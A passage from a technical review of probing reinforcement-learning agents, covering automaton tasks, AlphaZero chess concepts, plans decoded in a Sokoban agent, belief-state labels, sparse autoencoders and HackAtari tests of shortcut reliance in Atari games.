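| Parity | PPO | 0.79 (0.67) | +0.13 |
| Divisible by three | A2C | 0.51 (0.48) | +0.02 |
| Divisible by three | PPO | 0.96 (0.48) | +0.34 |

Return and probe gap are both higher with PPO. Its gap of +0.34 is nearly as high as the +0.36 of agents that Allchin trained both to win and to predict the true state. With five times as much training, A2C reached a return of 0.95 and a gap of +0.34 on divisibility by three, but on parity it stayed at the level of random play, with a gap of +0.02.

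One possible explanation is that the reward contains almost no information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence cancels any effect of an early choice on the chance of winning. An action followed by ten more steps affects the result only if the agent controls all ten, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Allchin proves a more general version of this, but only for agents whose later choices ignore the symbols in between. An agent that reacts to those symbols can avoid the problem, so the proof doesn't show that parity is impossible to learn.

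### The state without high return, and high return without the state

In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 0 leaves both states unchanged and a 1 swaps them. No symbol erases the effect of earlier ones, so an agent has to keep track of the state over the whole sequence. An automaton that only records whether the last bit was 0 also has two states, but each new bit overwrites the previous state.

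Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated automata, with five agents for each, and counted the state as recovered if the probes' mean recovery (the share of the gap between the majority baseline and a perfect score) was at least 0.5. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed this test, compared with 20 of the other 50. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed little, as 103 of the 106 failures remained. With a return of 0.85 as the threshold for good play, all 153 automata fall into four groups:

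| | Return at least 0.85 | Return below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| State recovered | 26 | 21 |
| State not recovered | 2 | 104 |

The probe failed on only 2 of the 28 automata on which agents played well. However, agents did not play well on 21 of the 47 automata where the probe succeeded. This count of 21 falls to 15 with a threshold of 0.80 and rises to 31 with 0.90. The proportions also depend on the mix of automata, since Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among random ones.

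The table compares different tasks, so an easy automaton can produce both a high return and a high probe score, as a small pool of pictures does in the sliding puzzles. Experiments that keep the task fixed and change what the agent learns about the state are better evidence. Allchin trained some agents to predict the true state as well as to win. On divisibility by 11, this raised the return by 0.43, from 0.46 with reward alone. On divisibility by two, where agents already reached 0.97, it made no real difference. So knowing the state does improve play if not knowing it was what held the agent back.

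Agents sometimes play badly even when they encode the state. In one task, where the agent wins if the sequence ends in 1000, the probe gap was +0.62, but the agents reached a return of only 0.41. On an automaton that checks the final digit of product barcodes, agents also played far below the optimum, but the probe gap was only +0.03. The returns alone are therefore not enough to tell which agents lacked the state and which failed to act on it. Across the hand-picked tasks, the rank correlation between the shortfall in return and the probe gap was only −0.29.

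A decodable state may also have little influence on the agent's choices. To test this, Allchin changed the agents' activations along the direction that the probe associates with a different state, and checked whether the preferred action switched to the one that suits that state. In seven agents trained to predict the state, the action switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for changes of the same size in a random direction. Five other agents were trained on reward alone, in a task where the sequence has to end in 101. In three of them the change had more effect than a random one, reaching 47% in one agent, but in the other two it had no more effect, even though the state was decodable.

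A preliminary experiment with Qwen2.5, an open language model from 2024, shows that return and probe accuracy can be nearly unrelated within a training run. The task was divisibility by seven, with sequences of eight symbols. Before any reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version had a return of 0.21, close to the 0.18 of random play, but a linear probe identified the state with an accuracy of 0.87 (averaged over the states, with chance at about 0.14). One later checkpoint had a return of 0.06 and a probe accuracy of 0.78, and another had a return of 0.86 and a probe accuracy of 0.46. Across the 12 checkpoints that Allchin probed, including the original model, the rank correlation between return and accuracy is −0.07. This figure is rough because the checkpoints come from only three training runs.

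### When score and skill should move together

A probe score should rise with skill if the agent needs the labeled information to choose well. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the return of each action when part of the state was hidden, and measured how much information their activations carried about the belief, the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. During training, the activations gained information about the variables that matter for the best action and lost information about other variables. Networks that could capture more information about the belief also earned higher returns.

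An average over all labels can therefore fall while an agent improves. Suppose training raises a Pong agent's F1 by 0.2 each for the ball and its own paddle, and lowers it by 0.4 each for the opponent's paddle and the game scores. The four-category average drops by 0.1, although the agent now tracks what it needs much better. Researchers who want to relate probe scores to skill should report each label separately and decide beforehand which ones the task requires.

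The agents also need to differ mainly in their encoders, as they did when Zhang and colleagues trained the later layers the same way each time. Otherwise, differences in the rest of the training can hide the encoders' effect. Lee and colleagues started from the same pretrained encoder and reached a human-normalised score of 0.451 when they kept it frozen and 0.366 when they trained it further. When they also reset the layers after it at regular intervals, the score rose to 0.601. A probe on the pretrained encoder would have given the same result in all three cases.

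Agents can also keep improving after probe accuracy is close to its maximum. In the sliding puzzles with one picture, probes on PPO agents were already 99.8% accurate. When the researchers trained such agents for the full 10 million steps, the average number of moves per solved puzzle fell from 214 to 31, but probe accuracy could rise by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Finally, an agent can play well without tracking the labelled state if a simpler strategy works nearly as well. In the task Allchin gave Qwen2.5, the best strategy that remembers only the last four symbols reaches 96% of the optimal return. An agent that learned this strategy would not need to track the remainder after division by seven, so a probe for the remainder could score poorly even though the agent played almost perfectly.

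## Which concepts can simulator labels capture, and which can they not?

Probes can only look for concepts that someone has labelled, and the way a researcher makes a label affects what a high or low score can mean. Simulator labels come from four sources:

| Source of the label | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Height of the ball in Pong | The researcher misreads the stored value |
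| Relations computed from stored values | Distance from ball to paddle, line of sight to a guard | The formula differs from the relation the agent uses |
| Running the game forward, or a solver or engine | Reachable squares, best move, chance of winning | The label depends on who plays on, or on the engine's judgement |
| The agent's own later behaviour | Direction of the agent's next move onto a square | A habit can look like a plan |

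### Relations computed from stored values

Even if every stored value is correct, a label computed from them can mislead. Suppose linear probes recover the ball's height as $w_b \cdot h + c_b$ and the paddle's height as $w_p \cdot h + c_p$. The difference between the two is $(w_b - w_p) \cdot h + (c_b - c_p)$, which is also a linear probe. A good score on the difference therefore adds little to two good scores on the heights. (It can still fail when a skilled agent keeps the paddle so close to the ball that the difference barely varies, because the errors of the two probes then outweigh it.)

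A linear probe can fail to recover the distance between ball and paddle, because the distance ignores which of them is higher. Suppose the ball is 20 or 10 pixels below the paddle, level with it, or 10 or 20 pixels above it, equally often. The distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20. If the network encodes the signed difference perfectly, the best linear probe for the distance predicts the mean of 12 every time, and R² is 0. This score suggests that the network has no information about the distance, even though the distance can be computed from the signed difference. Labelling the signed difference, or adding a small nonlinear probe, avoids this mistake.

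To label line of sight, a researcher can trace a straight line from the agent to a guard and check whether it crosses a wall. The researcher has to decide whether a line that touches the corner of a wall counts as blocked. If the game's guards follow a different rule, a well-trained agent will have learned the game's rule and will appear wrong at the corners when compared with the labels. If the source code is available, calling the function that the guards use is safer.

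### Labels from running the game forward

Simulator labels can capture some concepts about what could happen next. A search over the map finds the squares that an agent can reach within ten moves, and a solver finds the best move in a puzzle. To estimate the chance of winning, a researcher can save the game, play it to the end from that point many times and count the wins.

The chance of winning from a given state depends on how well the agent plays. In Allchin's parity task, the chance from the same state is 0.75 with perfect play and 0.5 with random play. A label computed with perfect play is therefore a poor measure of a mediocre agent's chance, and an agent's accurate estimate of its own chance would look like an error. Best-move labels have a similar problem when several moves are equally good, because the solver returns only one of them and the others are then counted as mistakes.

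Estimates from repeated play are also noisy. If a player wins 30 of 100 continuations, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 100}$, or about 0.046. Suppose the true chance of winning varies between frames with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise then makes up about a sixth of the label's variance, so even a probe that predicted the true chance exactly would reach an R² of only 0.83.

### Chess concepts computed with an engine

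Programmers have written formulas for some concepts that chess programs don't store as values, such as king safety. The chess engine Stockfish rates a position by combining scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used these scores from Stockfish 8 as probe labels in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a board position, and they also wrote 116 functions of their own, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

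AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitating people. Its network takes a position and outputs an expected result and a probability for each move, which a tree search uses to choose a move. The probes tested only the network, at each of its 20 blocks. Each block has 16,384 activations and the probes had at most 100,000 training positions, so they could overfit. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalized the absolute size of the probes' weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

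The researchers tested every saved version of the network on the same positions from human games, so changes in AlphaZero's style of play could not affect the scores. They plotted the scores by layer and training step, starting from the untrained network, which serves as a random-network baseline.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. Many also emerged at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's expected result. Material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

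Some chess concepts are easy to compute from the input, which marks the squares of each type of piece. A linear probe can count material by giving every queen one weight and every pawn another. The probe can also detect a bishop pair by counting bishops, since a player's two bishops stand on squares of different colours unless one is a promoted pawn. Mobility is better evidence of learning because it depends on how pieces block each other.

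Engine labels also reflect the engine's own way of scoring positions. The probes did not reproduce the concepts completely, possibly because the network learned king safety imperfectly or because it learned a better version than Stockfish's formula. The second explanation is realistic because AlphaZero, with its search, plays better than any human, but the probe score cannot distinguish between the two. A probe for Stockfish's overall score may also be detecting the network's prediction of the game's result, which AlphaZero trains it to make.

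### A Sokoban agent's next moves

Behaviour-based labels don't rely on the engine's evaluations, because the researcher uses what the agent does as the right answer. The most detailed example is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, in which Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban.

In their version of the puzzle, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step. It observes each square as one of seven types, such as a wall or a box on a target.

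The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer's memory, called the cell state, holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. All three layers update their memory three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

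Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels:

- The agent's approach direction is the direction in which the agent will move the next time it steps onto the square.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both labels can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means that the event will not happen again in the episode. The labels change as the agent moves, and a researcher can fill them in only after the episode has ended. They also depend on the agent, so two agents on the same board can have different correct labels. A concept in the chess study is a function of the position alone, but here it is a function $C(x_t, (i,j), \theta)$ of the board $x_t$, the square $(i,j)$ and the agent's weights $\theta$. Because the agent has a memory, the concept also depends on the earlier boards.

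A 1x1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers at the matching position of the cell state. It has one weight per number and class, for a total of 160 parameters. A 3x3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring positions and has 1,440 parameters. Both are small relative to the data, which came from 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes on different levels. The baseline uses the same kinds of probe, fitted to the raw observation.

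Most squares have the label "never", so the paper reports macro F1, the average F1 over the five classes. Averaging the class scores in its appendix gives:

| Label | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach direction | 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's approach direction | 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
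| Box push direction | 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Always guessing "never" scores at most 0.20. The 1x1 probes on the raw observation score barely higher, because their only input is the contents of the square itself.

That makes the raw observation an easy baseline to beat. The agent's layers pass information between neighbouring squares and also feed a summary of the whole board back to every position, so the 32 numbers at one square can reflect distant boxes. An untrained DRC network would do some of this too. The probes' scores rose mostly during the first 50 million steps of training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them. But some of the rise could still come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular and therefore easier to predict.

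Bush and colleagues also tested labels for the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. Probes for these labels used the whole cell state and had 10,240 parameters, but they beat probes on the raw observation by only a small margin. Labels by square and labels by time step describe the same future, but the network apparently stores it by square ("from this square, push right") and not as a numbered list of actions. If they had tested only the labels by time step, they might have concluded that the agent represents little of its future.

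### How the decoded plan forms

The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues treat these arrows as the agent's internal plan and track how they change from tick to tick. In their examples, some paths grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several can grow during the same tick.

The paths also change before the agent carries them out. In one level, the arrows after the first tick lead a box down a short corridor, but pushing it there would block the agent's way to another box. Over the next ticks, a longer path replaces this one. In other levels, two boxes start with paths to the same target, and one path then switches to a different target.

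These examples are hand-picked, five for each pattern, and the decoded plans often contain errors, especially in the agent's own moves between pushes. In a larger and more convincing test, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks on an unchanging board. The macro F1 for both labels rose over these ticks. Since the board did not change, the network's own computation must have brought the decoded plan closer to what the agent later did.

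The time the agent needs also depends on the puzzle. In one set of levels, a box sits next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10, and three for length 14. A backward search from the end of the corridor would also take longer in a longer corridor.

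### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues changed it. Adding a probe's weight vector $w_k$ for class $k$ to the cell state at a square,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

pushes the probe's prediction for that square towards class $k$. If the agent relies on the same direction in its activations, its behaviour should change too.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had started along it. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the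 long route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Edit | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. Their success varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the agent's path. The trained vectors did much better in most cases, but their advantage was only 25 points for the box's route at layer 1.

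Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor that it must not block. Adding the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels that it otherwise failed. At layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's route did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edits worked much better than the path edits.

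Edits sometimes worked better at a layer other than the one with the best probe score. In a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per step, probes for the box push direction were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the box's route succeeded far more often at layer 6. The researchers suspect that the network represents its plan for the boxes in several layers and revises it in only one.

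### A plan or a forecast of habit

A high score on a behaviour-based label doesn't by itself show that the agent has a plan. Once trained, the Sokoban agent always takes its highest-ranked action, and the game has no chance events, so the board and the agent's memory fully determine its future moves. A probe will score well on any network that makes some of these moves easy to extract. For example, if an agent followed a fixed rule of pushing each box to the nearest target, a probe could predict its pushes from features as simple as the direction of that target.

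Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a planner must form sequences of possible actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does. The probe scores and the connected paths support the first condition. Editing the activations supports the third, since it made the agent walk or push along a route that it would otherwise have avoided. That change in behaviour would be hard to explain if the activations held only a forecast that played no part in choosing moves.

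The evidence for evaluation is weaker. The edits show that the agent follows the route in its cell state, but not how the network produced that route. A network could drop a blocked path because it predicts the consequences, or because it has learned to recognise many patterns of boxes and walls that lead to failure. The longer waiting time for longer corridors favours a search, although a pattern that has to spread from square to square would also take longer. Such a spreading pattern differs little from a search, and the paper's broad definition of planning probably covers both.

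Levels unlike those in training can also test for a habit. The researchers showed the network levels that contained boxes and targets but no agent, and the probes still decoded paths from the boxes to the targets. These levels have no correct labels, because there is no agent to make future moves. The result therefore depends on trusting the probe outside the data it was fitted on. In some of these levels the plan later vanished, and the researchers don't know why.

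In a second case, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed three driving models, including one trained with PPO, for the positions of vehicles one to four seconds later. For the agent's own car, this is a behaviour-based label. When the researchers edited a model's prediction for another vehicle, for example to show it heading into the agent's path, the decoded plan for the agent's car changed in 37 of 58 cases for the PPO agent, and in 36 of 59 and 40 of 64 cases for the other two models.

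These edits support a weaker conclusion than the ones in Sokoban, because the count refers to the plan a second probe decoded, not the route the car then drove. The labels are also too coarse to capture many lane changes, because they divide the surroundings into squares of 12.5 by 12.5 metres. In simulated traffic, the models drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on other vehicles in a spurious way, which a good average score can hide.

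### The true state and the agent's belief

A Sokoban agent can see the whole board. In many other games, though, the simulator stores things that the agent has no way of knowing, so the agent can't be expected to match a label for the true state. Even a perfect reasoner could know only the belief, which is the probability $b(s)$ of each state $s$ given the agent's past observations and actions.

After an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

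$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

$T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and $O(o' \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o'$ in the new state. The inner sum predicts the current state, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

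Suppose a monster is equally likely to be hiding in the left or the right of two closed rooms. At each step the agent hears a noise, which comes from the monster's side 80% of the time. Between steps, the monster has a 10% chance of changing rooms.

1. The first noise comes from the left. The belief that the monster is on the left rises from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8$.
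2. The monster may now move, which lowers the belief to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.
3. If the second noise also comes from the left, the belief rises to $0.74 \times 0.8 / (0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2) = 0.92$. If it comes from the right, the belief falls to 0.42.

The first noise points to the wrong side in one game out of five. If an agent's activations after that noise contain the correct belief and nothing else about the monster, a probe for the true room will be right 80% of the time, and no better agent could raise that number. In the other 20% of games, the probe gives the wrong room because the agent had good reason to believe the monster was there.

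A low score can also mean that the agent reasons badly, so the researcher needs the correct belief for comparison. If the simulator's rules are known and it has few states, the researcher can compute this belief exactly with the formula. A regression probe can then use $b(\text{left})$ as its label, and could reach an R² of 1 for the ideal agent in the example.

We can also read the belief from a softmax probe trained on the true rooms if we look at its probabilities and not just its top guess. Minimising the cross-entropy makes the predicted probability match how often the monster is on the left among similar activations. For the ideal agent, the probe should therefore output 0.8 after the first noise. Its cross-entropy cannot fall below the uncertainty in the belief, which is 0.72 bits at this point, so it is fairer to score the probe against this limit than against a perfect prediction.

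Lambrechts directly compared recurrent agents with the correct belief. Some of the tasks were T-shaped mazes, which have few enough states to compute the belief exactly. This is impractical in the Mountain Hike tasks, where positions are continuous, so the researchers used a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guessed states, moves each one according to the rules of the game and favours those that fit the latest observation. For other games, a simulator that can run many copies of itself can provide belief labels in the same way, although the number of copies needed grows quickly with the number of hidden quantities.

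To measure how closely the activations follow the belief, Lambrechts used mutual information:

$$I(h; b) = \iint p(h, b) \log \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\, p(b)}\, dh\, db$$

The mutual information between the activations $h$ and the belief $b$ is zero if they are unrelated. A neural network estimated it from samples by maximising a lower bound. Because mutual information also captures nonlinear dependence, a linear probe may not be able to extract the relevant parts of the belief, even though the activations gained information about them.

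The belief contains everything from the past that an agent needs to act optimally, so an agent has no reason to represent the true state any better than the belief allows. It also has no reason to keep the parts of the belief that don't affect its choices. A probe for a hidden object can therefore fail because the agent never received the information, because it had no use for the object, or because it failed to draw the right conclusion, and only the last is a fault in the agent.

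In the driving study, probes on the trained models clearly identified the other vehicle's area only in the last second before a collision. Jeon and colleagues see this as a failure to predict early enough to avoid the crash. They may well be right, but the models observe only part of the scene, and the label comes from the path the other vehicle later took, which nobody could have known for certain four seconds earlier. A supervised predictor trained on the same observations would show how early the danger was foreseeable.

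### Intention and preference

An agent's later behaviour is also an imperfect label for its current plan, because the plan can change when circumstances do. Bush and colleagues added a wall to some Sokoban levels after the first step, blocking the route that the agent had apparently planned for a box. The decoded plan then changed to a route around the wall. A label for the first step based on behaviour over the whole episode would record the later route, so a probe that correctly decoded the plan at that step would be marked wrong.

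A researcher can partly remedy this by saving the game at the first step, letting the agent continue without the new wall, and using those moves as labels. They show what the agent would have done if nothing had changed. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the researcher can run many such continuations to estimate the likelihood of each route. But these labels still describe behaviour, and an agent that chooses one step at a time may follow a route that it never represented in advance.

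Preferences are even harder to label. The simulator stores the reward that the researchers chose for training, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. A researcher can offer the agent two options and label the one it takes, but this label doesn't explain the choice. Suppose a Sokoban agent always starts with the nearest box. It may prefer near boxes in themselves, or it may be saving steps, since each step reduces the reward by 0.01. The label is "nearest box" in both cases. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by using levels in which starting with the nearest box takes extra steps, but other explanations would remain, and researchers could not tell from any stored value which one is true. Whether goals can serve as probe labels at all depends on how one defines a goal.

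### Features that nobody has named

An agent may also use a feature that people have no word for, so nobody would think to label it. Unsupervised methods search the activations for structure without labels. McGrath and colleagues applied one such method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to AlphaZero. It approximates the activations as weighted sums of a small number of recurring patterns. The weights must be zero or positive, so the patterns can't cancel each other out. This suits AlphaZero because the activations at the end of its blocks are never negative. The researchers found factors related to the choice of moves but describe this part of their work as preliminary.

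A sparse autoencoder is a newer method with a similar aim. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce the agent's activations $h$ while using few hidden units at a time:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalises reproduction errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the hidden units, so most of them stay at zero on any given frame. This sparsity is meant to make each hidden unit, or feature, stand for one recognisable thing, even where a unit of the original network responds to several. According to Jeon and colleagues, *Words in Motion* (2025) combines this method with probes to interpret and control the motion that a driving model predicts for its own vehicle.

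The result is a list of numbered features without names. To interpret one, a researcher looks at the frames in which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Testing the guess requires labels. Suppose a feature in a Pong agent is active in 1,000 frames, and the ball is within 10 pixels of the paddle in 900 of them. The simulator labels show that the ball is that close in 3,000 frames overall. As a detector for "ball near paddle", the feature therefore has a precision of 0.90 but misses 70% of the relevant frames, giving a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.45. It may respond only when a near ball is also approaching, which the labels can also test.

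Some features will match no label or combination of labels. Such a feature can be a concept the agent uses that nobody has named, or an artefact of the method. Sparse autoencoders may also miss features that the agent's choices depend on, because omitting a feature that changes the activations only slightly adds little to the loss. A similar bias made image-generating encoders miss the ball in Atari games.

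*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) studies such concepts without naming them. It searches AlphaZero's activations for new chess concepts, representing each as a direction with few non-zero entries, and uses earlier versions of the network to select complex positions for the search. It keeps only concepts that can be taught to another AI agent, which helps to rule out artefacts. It also compares AlphaZero's games with human ones to check that the concepts are new.

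The researchers illustrated each concept with a set of chess puzzles instead of defining it in words. To test whether people can understand and apply the concepts, they had four of the world's top grandmasters study the puzzles and parts of AlphaZero's search. Four players are a very small sample, and few other games have experts of this calibre. The method also assumes that a single concept explains a whole plan, which *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* lists among its limitations. An unnamed feature in an Atari or driving agent would need a different test, such as changing the feature and recording what the agent then does.

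## How can one test whether the agent uses what a probe decodes?

A network can carry information that does not affect its output, so a probe score does not show whether the agent uses what the probe decodes. To test this, a researcher has to change the game, for example by moving the ball, or change the agent's activations directly, and then observe what the agent does.

Research on older language models showed that a probe can decode information that a model barely uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. A probe on this network recognised the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors, since both scores fell to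 about 63% without them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed linguistic properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found no correlation between this decline and how well a probe could predict the property. *Probing via Prompting* found that removing the parts of GPT-2 most important for decoding semantic roles (who did what to whom) raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.1 more than removing random parts.

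### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The two heights are therefore closely correlated, and an agent could steer by either one. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choice, don't show which one it uses. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) points out that on trained Pong agents these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. In earlier experiments by Delfosse and others, agents could no longer catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, which suggests that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. An observer who saw only the maps could easily conclude that the agent had learned to track the ball.

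HackAtari is a collection of modified Atari games for testing such suspicions. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites bytes of the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, memory cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect, as with the copied position in Warlords, because the program replaces the new value at the next time step without using it.

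In the Lazy Enemy variation, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. The 2024 code compares the ball's position in successive frames to determine which way it is moving. While the ball moves towards the agent, the code keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball, so the paddle's position no longer indicates where the ball is.

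Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the original game for 10 million frames. These agents won by an average of 16.0 points in the original and lost by 12.6 in the variation. Agents trained on the variation won by 18.1 points, so the same kind of network can learn to play it well without the moving paddle as a guide. Human players scored −13.7 in the original and −12.2 in the variation, but this comparison is weaker because there were only a few players and they were already losing heavily in the original.

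Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with six training methods and added more games. Most of the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table gives the scores of three of them before and after each change:

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
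| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move one pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner | Enemy flyers stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

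In Pong, the scores of the other three agents, all variants of DQN, fell from 5 to −13, from 19 to −18 and from 20 to −16. Only the agent trained with IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once, kept most of its score. This exception needs independent replication because the agent was mediocre to begin with and Blüml and colleagues had to run it on a separate machine with different software. They suggest several features of IMPALA that could explain the exception but did not test them separately.

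About 130 people also played 15 of the games, each playing one game and one variation of it. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so most of these variations do not make the games harder for people.

### What a fall in score can show

A fall in score doesn't by itself show what information an agent was using. In Kangaroo, agents usually collect points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes their main source of points. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the version without monkeys from the start, and these agents scored zero too, so a score of zero there is poor evidence that an agent had relied on a shortcut. The Pong result is much stronger evidence because agents trained on the Pong variation did learn to win.

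Even in Pong, an agent that makes mistakes against a motionless opponent may be steering by the opponent's paddle, or it may track the ball but make mistakes because it has never seen an opponent stand still. A researcher could distinguish these explanations with a more specific edit, shifting the opponent's paddle 15 rows down from its usual position in every frame and leaving the ball alone. An agent that steers by the opponent's paddle should then place its own paddle about 15 rows too low. If the unfamiliar picture confuses the agent instead, its errors should go in both directions.

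The same idea works on single frames. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, measured down from the top of the screen, and the researcher puts the ball at 60 and the opponent's paddle at 140. An agent that steers by the ball should move up, and one that steers by the opponent's paddle should move down. Because most agents receive the last four frames together, the edit has to last at least four frames. Otherwise the paddle appears to jump, and the agent may be responding to the jump.

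Comparison edits show how sensitive an agent is to unfamiliar images in general. A Breakout agent trained with PPO played as well as before when all the bricks were turned red, but scored almost nothing when the ball and paddle were. The agent can therefore cope with some unusual colours, so its failure with a red ball and paddle must have a more specific cause. These edits don't show whether the ball's colour or the paddle's matters more, because the researchers changed both together.

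### How a probe for the ball can detect the paddle

The correlation that allows an agent to take a shortcut can also mislead a probe. Suppose an encoder represents only the height of the opponent's paddle, and a probe for the ball's height outputs that number unchanged. The table shows four frames of normal play and the same four frames after a researcher has moved the paddle:

| Ball's height | Paddle's height, normal play | Paddle's height, edited |
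|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 140 |
| 100 | 95 | 180 |
| 140 | 145 | 60 |
| 180 | 175 | 100 |

In normal play, every prediction is off by 5. The squared errors add up to 100, compared with 8,000 for always predicting the mean, so R² is 0.99. The probe scores this well even though the activations contain no information about the ball beyond what can be inferred from the paddle. In the edited frames, every prediction is off by 80, the squared errors add up to 25,600, and R² falls to −2.2.

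An encoder that represents both heights can also do badly in this test. The heights are nearly interchangeable in normal play, so a ridge probe may give each of them half the weight. Its errors in the edited frames are then 40, and R² is only 0.2, even though the activations contain the ball's exact height. To find out whether an encoder represents the ball's height, the researcher has to refit the probe on many frames in which the two heights vary independently. The refitted probe will then rely on the ball's height alone and score close to 1, while a probe refitted on an encoder that represents only the paddle's height will score about 0.

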